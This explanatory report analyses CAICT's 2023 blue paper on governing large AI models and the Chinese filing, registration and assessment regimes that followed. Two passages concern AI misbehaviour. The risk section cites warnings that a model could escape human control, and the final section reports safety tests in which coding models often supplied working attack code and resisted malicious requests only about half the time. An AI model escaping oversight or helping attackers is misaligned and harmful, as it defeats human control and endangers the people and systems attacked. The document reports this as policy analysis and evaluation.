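# CAICT's agile, multi-party co-governance model for large AI models

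## The 2023 report, its authors and the rules it responded to

The Large Model Governance Blue Paper is a Chinese policy report on how to govern large AI models (usually called foundation models or large language models in English). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, published it in November 2023 with a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It proposes that regulators revise their rules often as the technology changes (known in Chinese policy texts as agile governance), that riskier systems face stricter requirements, and that government, companies, industry bodies and the public share the work of governance. The report is advisory, and the legal duties it describes come from regulations that other bodies had already issued.

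*大模型治理蓝皮报告（2023 年）* (2023), the full Chinese text by CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is subtitled "From Rules to Practice" and runs to 68 numbered pages. The title page lists CAICT's Institute of Policy and Economics and the Key Laboratory of Intelligent Algorithm Security at the academy's Institute of Computing Technology. The first of the six chapters introduces the technology and its risks, and the second sets out a general framework for governing it. The third and longest, at about twenty pages, covers training data, intellectual property, ethics and online content. The fourth surveys the United States, the European Union, Britain and international organisations. Only the fifth, on the tools China already uses, and the sixth, on what it should do next, deal mainly with China, and together they fill about a dozen pages. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, translated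 large parts of these two chapters as *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)*. Much of the rest of the report summarises what other governments were doing in the year after ChatGPT's release. In the preface, CAICT says it hopes to offer a useful reference to people who take part in governing large models.

### CAICT, its alliance and its ministry

CAICT is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, counts CAICT among the most promising partners for foreign evaluators. It considers CAICT influential partly because its experts contribute to policy and legislation and often publish articles setting out the ministry's position on current questions. CAICT has also tested AI systems as a third party since 2018, and by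 March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei and Baidu.

It also manages China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which brings companies and research bodies together. By a 2021 count, the alliance had more than 500 members, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. In 2019 it drafted a joint pledge for the industry, in which companies undertook to keep AI systems secure and controllable and to help write standards that would define those terms. In October 2023, a month before the blue paper, the alliance announced a project with CAICT on aligning general-purpose AI with human values. A year later, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found no output from that project.

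None of this is legislative power. Companies take CAICT's tests largely because a good score helps sell a product, and the alliance's pledge is voluntary. Still, by writing the tests, CAICT gains some say over what "safe" means to any company that wants a good mark, even if a bad one carries no fine. Its closeness to officials also gives it some influence. According to *ChinAI #343*, a later CAICT report on AI safety had four authors, who came from CAICT itself, the AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security.

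Both institutions behind the blue paper also have a stake in its subject. The Chinese testing services it lists include CAICT's own platform for assessing the safety of large models. The detection tools include LLMDet, which the Institute of Computing Technology developed to trace a text to the model that produced it. That institute had also helped write the national standard for assessing the security of machine-learning algorithms. Both institutions therefore know this work at first hand, and they are recommending more work for themselves when they recommend more testing.

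The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), not MIIT, is the lead regulator of generative AI. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes the CAC as the country's primary internet and cyber regulator. MIIT was one of seven departments that signed the 2023 rules on generative AI, and CAICT was not a signatory. The blue paper therefore comes from the part of government responsible for industry and discusses rules that came mainly from the part responsible for information.

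### The rules in force in November 2023

China had no general AI law when the blue paper appeared, though the State Council, the central government's executive, had put one on its legislative plan that June. China did have three sets of departmental rules, all led by the CAC. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* treats them as a trilogy, each addressing a particular concern.

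The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They responded to public anger at shopping platforms that charged different customers different prices, and at delivery companies that used algorithms to overwork their riders. The provisions gave users the right to switch recommendations off and to receive an explanation when an algorithm significantly affected their interests. They also created a register on which providers of certain algorithms must file information with the CAC, and which was later used for generative AI as well.

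The provisions on "deep synthesis" followed in January 2023, after deepfake images had spread and enabled fraud. Deep synthesis is the regulators' neutral term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The provisions required labels on synthetic content and made providers responsible for protecting personal information in their training data. By then the public was already using ChatGPT, which had a much wider range of uses than making deepfakes.

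The third set is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. According to the official text, a CAC meeting approved the Measures on 23 May. Six other departments then gave their consent, and the Measures came into force on 15 August. Zou and Zhang call them the first binding instrument anywhere aimed specifically at generative AI, and point out that Chinese regulators often use "interim" rules to try out an approach before committing to a higher-level law. In that sense, the CAC was already doing some of what the blue paper would recommend three months later.

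Between April and July the text became a good deal milder. Kawashima (川島, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a Japanese study of the balance between regulation and innovation, describes an abrupt turn from a draft heavy with control to a text that made more room for new technology. The changes were concrete:

- The July text leaves out organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.
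- The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model after they learned of unlawful output. The final text dropped the deadline and accepted other ways of dealing with such content.
- A duty to prevent false information became, in Asia Society's account, a duty to increase transparency and reduce harmful falsehoods. A model that sometimes invents facts could hardly have met the original wording.
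- The article on penalties lost its fines and its power to end a service for good, as PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) records. Where no existing law sets a penalty, regulators are to seek correction first, and to suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious.

It is unclear how much the first of these changed. Zou and Zhang read the draft as covering more than services for the public, but the draft clause that PwC quotes already referred to developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China. The July text may therefore have clarified the scope of the rules more than it narrowed it. That clarification was still useful to a laboratory or a bank with an internal chatbot.

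The edits did not all serve the same purpose. Cai (2023), in *新法速递 |《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, a law firm's side-by-side comparison, shows that the opening article gained the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis, which suits a text meant to encourage development. The article also gained national security and the public interest as stated aims, neither of which the draft's version had mentioned. The strict rules on content also remained. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers and users to uphold core socialist values, and forbids content that incites the subversion of state power.

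Zou and Zhang credit the milder text to comments from companies, academics and others during the consultation. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese policy has cycled between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership judges the country's technological standing and its economy. The two explanations are broadly compatible. In the spring of 2023, Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and some prominent Chinese scholars held that falling behind was the greatest danger.

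The heaviest procedural duties in the Measures fall on providers whose services have "public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力), meaning services that can sway what the public thinks or move people to act together. Article 17 requires these providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. The phrase predates the current wave of AI. CAICT traces the assessment duty to a 2017 rule on new technologies in online news, and then to a broader rule of 2018. The second rule is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services* (2018), issued jointly with the Ministry of Public Security. It came out on 15 November 2018 and took effect on 30 November, but the blue paper misstates the date.

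The phrase is a loose trigger. It sets no threshold for users, model size or computing power, so a company cannot use those measures to conclude that it falls outside. Under the 2022 rules, the phrase mostly applied to the larger social media platforms. Asia Society describes the security review and registration as duties on public-facing generative AI products in general, which is broader than the wording of Article 17. A chatbot open to anyone can plausibly meet either half of the test. The test concerns political reach, so a model that was dangerous in another way, such as by aiding cyberattacks, would not meet it on that ground alone.

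### The blue paper's diagnosis

CAICT and its co-authors start with a wider set of concerns. They sort the risks of large models into four groups, with about three risks in each, and cite a set of cases, nearly all foreign.

The first group covers flaws in the technology. One is "emergence", in which a model that passes a certain size gains abilities nobody trained into it. Nobody can yet say where that threshold lies. CAICT concludes that a model's abilities are unpredictable and hard to control, and it cites AI researchers' warnings that a powerful enough model could escape human control with catastrophic results. The second group is harm to individuals. The blue paper describes the case of an American law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of harassing students on a trip to Alaska that never took place. The third group is harm to companies, such as leaks of business secrets. Within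 twenty days of Samsung's semiconductor division opening ChatGPT to its staff, employees had entered confidential data several times. The fourth group is harm to society, including a widening gap between those who can build or use large models and those who cannot. CAICT puts the cost of one GPT-4 training run at 63 million dollars and infers that few companies or countries can keep up.

The scheme is a convenient checklist, but its categories overlap. The first group sorts risks by cause and the other three sort them by who is harmed, so the same problem can appear twice. For example, the professor's case also involves "hallucination", the tendency of models to invent facts, which CAICT lists under technical flaws. Attacks that trick a model with doctored inputs appear under both technical flaws and society. CAICT also does not weight the four groups, so a regulator cannot use the classification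 alone to decide which risk to deal with first.

The Interim Measures put political content first, but the blue paper's risk chapter mentions political interference only once, as one of the uses of deepfakes, and covers jobs, privacy, copyright and dependence on machines at far greater length. This emphasis is roughly what one would expect from an industry ministry's think tank, though CAICT acknowledges in a later chapter that content security is the core concern of the official assessments.

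From risks the argument moves to regulation. Older methods, CAICT writes, meet three difficulties with large models:

1. AI that evolves on its own is hard to control.
2. Models change so fast that regulators struggle to follow.
3. Opaque systems make it hard to assign blame when something goes wrong.

The blue paper concludes that a regulator can no longer settle matters once and for all by approving a system in advance. Its whole diagnosis is one sentence in the preface, repeated almost word for word in the second chapter. It does not examine a case in which prior approval failed or name a Chinese rule with this defect.

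The reasoning can be inferred from the rest of the text. Approval certifies a system as it was when tested. If new abilities are discovered later, or the company replaces the model, the certificate no longer describes the system accurately. This is a good argument against one-time approval, but it still leaves room for checks before launch, and CAICT still lists filing first among its recommended tools.

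The third difficulty supports the conclusion less well. If nobody can establish why a model did what it did, that hampers investigation and liability afterwards at least as much as approval beforehand, and a cautious regulator might demand more proof before launch. Fast change could likewise justify a new approval for every major version. The three difficulties show that a single early check is not enough, but they do not by themselves show that lighter, more flexible rules should replace it. CAICT's case for such rules also depends on its premise that regulation should leave room for innovation.

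CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance in industry, still finds that traditional management mechanisms suit AI poorly. It adds that AI is harder to test than conventional networks and data systems, and that defences against its risks are still exploratory.

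## Agile, tiered and shared governance: what each principle requires

### Agile governance

CAICT proposes agile governance (敏捷治理) in place of one-off approval. It traces the idea to the World Economic Forum's 2018 discussions of how to make policy for fast-moving technologies. CAICT quotes a definition of agile governance as a set of flexible, fluid and adaptive actions or methods, and a human-centred, inclusive and sustainable way of making decisions. This is closer to a list of virtues than to a procedure. CAICT draws two requirements from it. Regulators must notice changes quickly and learn from them, and developers, deployers and users must take part in monitoring and discussing policy over the long term.

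The blue paper cites a 2019 article by Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University, for the practical details of agile governance. Broad principles set the main direction and flexible measures supplement them, so a regulator can change a measure without revising the principles. Regulators and companies depend on each other. Officials who talk to companies often, and with mutual trust, better understand where the technology is going and can prepare for its risks. Regulators should also "move fast" (下手快) while leaving room for error. Moving fast helps companies too, because a company has lower sunk costs if a regulator objects before it commits to a technical route or business model. Room for error means that a company may correct low-risk faults itself.

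Early intervention conflicts with room for error, because a regulator cannot step in at once and also wait for the company to fix the problem. The choice has to depend on the level of risk, so officials need a way to grade risk before they can apply agile governance.

CAICT also claims that agile governance has become fairly common internationally. It offers three supporting examples and one counterexample.

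| Example | Why CAICT cites it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| US bill for a digital platform commission, May 2023 | A timetable for writing codes of conduct, and an expert panel that tracks results and then restarts the process | Lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025 |
| UK white paper, March 2023 | "Proportionate" regulation through existing regulators | The government confirmed the approach in February 2024, without giving its principles statutory force |
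| European Parliament's draft AI Act, June 2023 | Regular dialogue between an AI office and developers, updated criteria for foundation models, and regulatory sandboxes | Became law in 2024, with sandboxes still in it |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (counterexample) | A critic found no clear procedure for assessing the law's effects and adjusting it | Lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended |

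These examples only weakly support CAICT's claim that the United States, the European Union and Britain had all introduced agile governance at some level. In November 2023 the American text was a bill and the European one a draft, which CAICT conceded was strict in its general tone. If a law with heavy fines and a British policy of avoiding new legislation both count as agile, the term covers almost any system that officials review from time to time. Canada is an awkward counterexample too. Later in the same chapter, CAICT cites the country's voluntary code for generative AI, meant to guide companies until the act took effect, as an example of useful transitional rules, and such a code is much like a flexible measure. Regular review, dialogue with developers and supervised trials were attracting interest abroad, but the examples do not show that governments had adopted them as a package.

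CAICT was elaborating a phrase that China's leadership had already approved. Guidance on research ethics from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council had called for agile governance by name, and the Interim Measures provided for "inclusive and prudent" regulation.

### Tiered regulation

CAICT looks mainly to Europe for ways to grade risk. The European Parliament's draft sorted uses of AI into four levels. It banned uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, with fines of up to 40 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing, had to manage risks throughout a system's life, control the quality of training data, keep logs and pass an assessment before sale. Limited-risk systems had to meet transparency requirements, and the draft placed no requirements on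 systems such as spam filters. CAICT also mentions Japan's Risk Chain Model, which sets different risk grades for different industries, and a German engineering association's VCIO model, which helps users judge the risk of an application.

All three grade the uses of AI. This is hard to apply to a large model, which has no single use, as CAICT's account of the European negotiations shows. A proposal in February 2023 would have classed systems that generate complex text without human supervision as high-risk. Microsoft and Google lobbied against including tools such as ChatGPT, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, toured Europe making the same case. By June the Parliament had taken foundation models off the high-risk list and set separate requirements for them, including evaluation, registration in an EU database and a summary of copyrighted training material.

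CAICT leaves open whether China should grade models or their uses. It recommends different measures for different settings and forms of deployment, but also a graded and classified list of large models (分级分类清单). The list would be developed through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where a regulator watches a product in use and may relax some rules. Officials would start in fields with mature applications, such as the media, education and medicine, where companies would test safeguards and identify risks. Regulators would use that experience to assess the models' risks, write the resulting criteria into official documents and industry standards, and revise them as circumstances changed.

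CAICT does not specify how many tiers there should be, which features would place a model in each tier, or what duties would follow. It also proposes no threshold for users, parameters or computing power, though it describes how the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million users, a tenth of the EU's population.

Waiting for the trials before setting a number is reasonable, because one chosen earlier might be arbitrary and one based on model size could go out of date within a year. But until the list exists, a company cannot tell which faults it may correct itself and which require an official's attention, so the agile part of the scheme has no settled boundary either. The proposed trials would also be better at finding some risks than others. A hospital pilot could show that a model misreads case notes, but it would be unlikely to show that the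 model can help someone attack a computer network, which is among the risks CAICT lists.

Chinese regulators have since set numerical thresholds in a narrower field, chatbots that offer emotional company. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that providers must carry out a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These thresholds measure how widely one type of product is used and don't grade the underlying model overall.

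### Four roles, and two kinds of rule

The blue paper calls its third principle coordinated governance by multiple parties (多元主体协同治理) and uses the term "social co-governance" (社会共治) in its recommendations. In this arrangement, government leads, companies govern themselves, industry disciplines itself and society supervises.

These roles carry uneven duties, and companies have the most. CAICT wants government to help companies find problems and improve their designs, resolve difficulties for those in pilot schemes, and get its own departments to share information and enforce rules together. Companies would submit periodic risk assessments, run internal monitoring and early-warning systems, promptly report major risks that have materialised, and keep channels open for users' complaints. In return, those that manage risk well could face reduced or no liability and get preference in state projects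 and procurement. For industry, CAICT recommends stronger third-party testing bodies whose qualifications are checked every year. For society, it recommends little beyond encouraging citizens to supervise.

CAICT's earlier chapter on who governs AI divides the actors differently, with separate headings for international organisations, national governments and companies. Industry alliances come under companies, and the public has no heading. The four-part formula appears only in the recommendations, so there is little analysis to support its fourth part, the public's role. For instance, CAICT does not propose publishing companies' risk reports, and citizens would find it hard to supervise a company without being able to read them.

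The parties would work with both soft law and binding law. Soft law means ethics codes, standards and guidelines that carry no legal penalty of their own. CAICT favours it for detailed rules because its makers can negotiate with those affected and revise the result quickly. Binding law sets limits that companies may not cross, whatever they have agreed among themselves. CAICT also sees soft law as a way to bridge gaps in binding law. A government can issue a voluntary code while legislators are still working, and standards bodies can turn a general duty into something an assessor can check.

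In China, standards and regulations are less distinct than the theory suggests, because a standard that shows a company how to satisfy the regulator can shape its conduct almost as strongly as a regulation. After the Interim Measures appeared, standards bodies associated with the CAC wrote detailed security requirements for generative AI. Singer and Sheehan describe these requirements as still highly burdensome, but say they give developers a clearer path to compliance.

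To see how the roles would fit together, suppose a company releases a chatbot for patients and discovers a month later that it sometimes recommends dangerous doses of a common drug.

- **The company** picks up the fault through its own monitoring or a patient's complaint. It switches off advice on doses and sends the authorities an incident report.
- **Government** brings in the health and internet regulators together. Because the fault threatens lives, they do not leave the correction to the company alone, and they check whether the repair works.
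- **Industry** bodies test other medical chatbots for the same error and add it to their standard assessments.
- **Society**, in the form of patients, doctors and journalists, reports further cases and watches whether the company keeps its word.

The blue paper supports each of these steps in outline, but it sets no deadline for the company's report, does not define a "major" risk and does not specify which department takes charge if two disagree. Part of the sequence is now binding for companion chatbots. Under the rules that Latham & Watkins summarise, a provider that discovers a major safety risk must act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service, and keep records.

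### Who holds the power

A prominent example of industry self-discipline came in early 2025, around the time the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, when sixteen companies announced safety commitments as part of an AIIA initiative. Singer and Sheehan find them substantially similar to the pledges that companies from around the world made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The commitments are soft law and include no penalty for companies that break them. CAICT manages the AIIA, so a ministry's think tank is involved in the industry's self-discipline. Singer and Sheehan add that Chinese companies used to have fairly wide latitude over their policies on the most advanced models, but may now hesitate to depart from the party's unspoken preferences.

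Researchers disagree about how much influence companies have. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) argue that the state does not simply command companies. Drawing on company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, they found that local governments often steer AI companies with subsidies and selective enforcement. Companies also help write the rules. SenseTime, Huawei and others sit on bodies that draft national AI standards, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat on China's top political advisory body to push for policies that favour self-driving cars.

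One of their cases resembles agile governance. In 2022 the city of Wuhan allowed Baidu to run driverless taxis commercially, although China had no national law on liability for such vehicles. By 2024 more than 400 were on the road. That year, a collision with a pedestrian brought new scrutiny of safety procedures and insurance. The city had moved quickly and allowed for mistakes, and a member of the public bore some of the risk.

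In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Wang (2026) argues that Chinese AI governance centres on the state. According to Wang, control of information is a core design requirement for Chinese models, and providers must filter training data and output accordingly. Wang also argues that China's international proposals stress sovereignty and cooperation between states, and give little attention to non-governmental actors or freedom of expression.

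The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different subjects. Cheng and Lim's regulatory cases mostly concern taxis, drones and industrial subsidies, where officials and companies both gain from growth. Cheng and Lim also acknowledge that public documents cannot capture every channel of state influence. Wang writes mostly about political speech and diplomacy, and does not examine how officials and companies bargain over a domestic rule. A company could have a real say in the areas Cheng and Lim study but almost none in those Wang studies. Neither study finds that ordinary citizens have much power.

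The dispute over AI companions involves both fields. On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* presents a critique by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a Chinese securities firm, who expected AI companies to object collectively. One point of dispute was training data, because an existing standard let companies train on users' data by default if users could reach the opt-out setting in no more than four clicks. Article 15 of the draft would have required separate consent for any use of their conversations. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* warned that such data would become almost impossible to obtain. The blog is written by an employee of a large Chinese technology company, so the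 warning partly reflects an interested party's view, but few users would be likely to share their chats if an app asked them directly.

The CAC and four other departments issued the final rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, as Chen (2026), in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, reports. Several provisions had changed:

- **Consent.** Providers need separate consent only to train on sensitive personal information in the conversations, according to Latham & Watkins. Other chat data no longer falls under that requirement.
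- **Scope.** The draft covered "emotional interaction" in general, a term that Jia and Long (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a law firm's commentary, thought might need further clarification. The final rules cover only ongoing emotional interaction, and expressly leave out customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not provide it.
- **Self-harm.** The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called a striking and logistically complicated demand. Latham & Watkins' summary of the final text speaks of intervening and contacting a guardian or emergency contact, which may or may not still involve a human takeover.

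Jeffrey Ding had predicted in ChinAI that the final version would differ meaningfully from the draft. He had also expected regulators to weaken the duty to use training data that reflects core socialist values, but a similar requirement remained. This fits the division between commercial and political matters, since the changes eased the cost of data for companies but preserved the state's control over ideology. It does not prove that lobbying caused the changes, because the draft went through public review and officials may have found parts of it unworkable themselves.

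Companies didn't get everything they might have wanted either. The final rules ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, and Caixin Global's *China's First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) reports that the rules prompted Alibaba and ByteDance to disable persona features in their chatbots. Users can copy and delete their chat history, but they lost the broader right to be asked before a company trains on it.

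MLex's *China sets rules for companionship AI, balances oversight with innovation* (2026) describes the final rules as "prudent and inclusive", with tiered supervision, which is close to the blue paper's wording. The rules were not especially fast, taking effect two years and eight months after CAICT warned in November 2023 that AI companions might draw people away from real relationships. By then large companies had built features that they had to switch off. Early intervention is supposed to prevent that kind of sunk cost.

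### Agility or a political cycle

Singer and Sheehan offer a rival explanation for the flexibility of Chinese rules, a cycle between control and growth. In their account, leaders loosen controls when they think China is behind in technology and tighten them when they feel strong. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods: light regulation until early 2020, a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022, a period of catching up after ChatGPT, and a "crossroads" since DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

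Under agile governance, rules should change when regulators learn something about the technology or its risks, whereas under the cycle they should change when the economy or China's technological position does. The softening of the generative AI rules between April and July 2023 fits the cycle better. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, and American export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. Baidu was among the companies that lobbied quietly. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the second signatory of the final text, which suggests that growth had become more important in the decision.

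The companion rules are harder to classify. They respond to a particular harm in a particular product, much as agile governance recommends, and regulators narrowed them after consultation. They also came when China's AI companies looked strong and its wider economy weak, a combination that Singer and Sheehan describe as new and hard to base predictions on. Their theory allows for either tightening or loosening in such a period, so rules that do some of both are weak evidence for or against it.

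Both learning and politics may have played a part. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have relaxed somewhat because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer spreads less easily than a viral post. If so, officials revised their view of a risk, as CAICT recommends, even if economic pressure made the revision welcome. Evidence that they had changed a rule because of incident reports or a supervised trial would support the agile explanation more clearly, but Singer and Sheehan mention neither in their account of the 2023 revision.

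## Filing, assessment and tracing: the three tools in practice

CAICT describes three tools that China was already using on large models in 2023. Companies filed their algorithms before launch, testers assessed models before launch and during operation, and investigators traced suspect content to its source. The law required filing and security assessment for services that could sway or mobilise the public. Tracing relied on techniques that were still immature.

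### Filing an algorithm

A filing centres on an algorithm and links it to the company responsible and its products. CAICT uses Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot as its example. Baidu enters itself as the responsible company, describes the underlying Ernie algorithm, and lists the products that run on it, the Ernie Bot app and website. The basic part of the form covers the algorithm's name, role and field of application, a safety self-assessment, and a statement of what Baidu will disclose to the public. The detailed part covers the data, the model, the algorithm's strategy, and its risks and safeguards. If the filing passes review, the CAC issues a number for the algorithm. Baidu must display that number prominently wherever it offers the service, with a link to the public information.

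One model can have several filing numbers because the deep synthesis rules distinguish companies that serve users from those that supply the technology. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that Baidu filed Ernie once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and once as a technology supplier, for its products for businesses.

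By November 2023 the CAC had issued 151 filing numbers for deep synthesis algorithms, and CAICT counted 100 of them as generative AI. Service providers held 64 of the 100 and technology suppliers held 36. Text generators made up 54 per cent, and generators of images, audio and video made up another 38 per cent. The filings came from 11 provinces, but Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai accounted for 87 per cent.

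CAICT lists problems with assessment and tracing but none with filing. Filing has a problem too, because the company writes its own safety assessment. The value of a filing therefore depends on how closely officials check it.

### A second registration

Officials checked some models very closely through a procedure that CAICT's chapter leaves out. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms gave providers ten working days after launch to file, which suggests a simple register. After the Interim Measures appeared, the CAC began running a separate registration for generative AI services, although Article 17 of the Measures only refers companies to the existing filing procedure. One Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that practice came first and formal law-making might follow.

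Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer, reconstructed the procedure from official documents, Chinese legal commentary and interviews with several lawyers between April and June 2024. A company usually completes the ordinary filing first, which is largely a formality. If its product is open to the public, it then submits a security self-assessment, its terms of service, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so the provincial cyberspace office can try the model before launch. If officials are not satisfied with the answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes for several rounds. The lawyers agreed that content security is the main concern.

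Scholars have disagreed about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who said that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence to launch. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had made registration work much like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

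The interviews support Sheehan's description for products offered to the public. Regulators see these models before launch and can keep them offline, which is the main power a licensing authority has. Zhang's description better fits the ordinary filing and the text of the Measures, which do not create a licence. A company also cannot formally fail. It revises the model and tries again, possibly for a long time, and the government publishes only the successes. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 per cent of China's 305 models were registered, but the rest had not necessarily been refused. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them.

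The lawyers interviewed contradicted one another on whether the company or the CAC starts the second registration, and on whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents. The procedure was also changing from month to month, but its two-part structure has lasted. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) still describe a "dual filing" requirement for generative AI products in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers.

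### What the counts measure

The series that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) now publishes for generative AI services does not start with the 151 numbers of 2023, which came from the algorithm register. The series stood at 190 in August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 at the end of 2025, with 446 of them added that year. The latest total, for 31 October 2026, is 1,245 services, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 additions in September and October included three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction.

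Local offices also register applications that call a model someone else has already filed. This gives a company three possible procedures:

| Procedure | What it covers | What the company does | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Algorithms in services that can sway or mobilise the public | Submits an online form and a self-assessment | 3,739 generative AI tools in mid-2025 |
| Generative AI filing | Generative AI services open to the public | Submits further documents, opens test accounts and adjusts the model until officials accept it | 1,245 services, October 2026 |
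| Local registration | Applications that call a filed model | Registers with the local cyberspace office | 955 applications, October 2026 |

The first count comes from an analysis by the consultancy Trivium that ChinAI's *Abandoned?* summarises.

These totals are a poor measure of how many models are in use or how safe they are. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's study of more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, found that the registers track families of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and later versions generally do not appear. CAICT had argued that approval before launch cannot keep up with fast-changing models, and a register that records a family once has the same problem. Contact between officials and companies may partly make up for this. Bit Wise reports that such contact appears to continue after launch, much as it does for social media platforms, but the public cannot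 see whether anyone has tested a new version.

Local governments also pay companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its maximum reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities offer one-off payments of 500,000 yuan or more. Five provinces and cities account for over 80 per cent of the models in Qian's data. A high number of filed models may therefore reflect financial competition between local governments as well as technical progress or diligent regulation.

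Filing has become faster in at least one city. Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months. Officials in Beijing now guide applicants one to one and have cut the average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and might reserve the thorough review for high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised "agile governance" and a simpler filing process. Local registration spares many companies the full review, but eligibility depends on whether an application uses a filed model, so a medical adviser and a joke generator built on the same model could take the same route.

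### Assessing a model

In November 2023 China had a national standard for assessing the security of machine-learning algorithms but none specifically for large models. CAICT found the testing market in disorder. Most test sets measured ability, using multiple-choice and true-or-false questions taken from exams. Research institutes and universities worked separately, there were too many standards, and inflated scores were a serious problem on the leaderboards. One model ranked tenth on the SuperCLUE leaderboard but near the top in a report by the consulting company IDC. The rankings may have differed because they measured different things, so neither was necessarily wrong, but customers had no common method for comparing them.

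TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, soon supplied more detailed rules for the official assessment. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures, and explains how to assess them. It lists more than 30 risks, including some familiar abroad, such as biased algorithms, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and others specific to China. It also includes guidance on how a model should answer questions about the country's political system and history. The final text added a requirement, absent from an October 2023 draft, to assess the security of the hardware and software that a model depends on.

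The document is only meant to inform a later national standard, but providers use it for the assessments they submit, and regulators can use it to judge a service. TC260's list of drafters includes Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, SenseTime and Zhipu AI, so companies helped write the requirements they have to meet. The list also includes universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but not CAICT, which therefore had no formal part in drafting the requirements that matter most for getting a model online.

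CAICT built its own benchmark and released the first version with the AIIA in April 2024. It covered a broad range of topics, including whether a model showed a desire for power or hostility to humanity. In the summer of 2025, Jeffrey Ding found that CAICT was the only one of three Chinese safety testers still publishing regular updates. But he also found that its first round of 2025 reported only on hallucination, and he concluded in ChinAI that the benchmark's scope was shrinking.

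Ding has since withdrawn that finding. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) explains that he had missed detailed tests of coding models. In July 2025 CAICT had rated 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek.

| CAICT's rating | Number of coding models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

The tests covered faulty code as well as deliberate misuse. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7 per cent of the time. The filing process could easily miss this danger, because a model can give acceptable political answers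 and still help an attacker.

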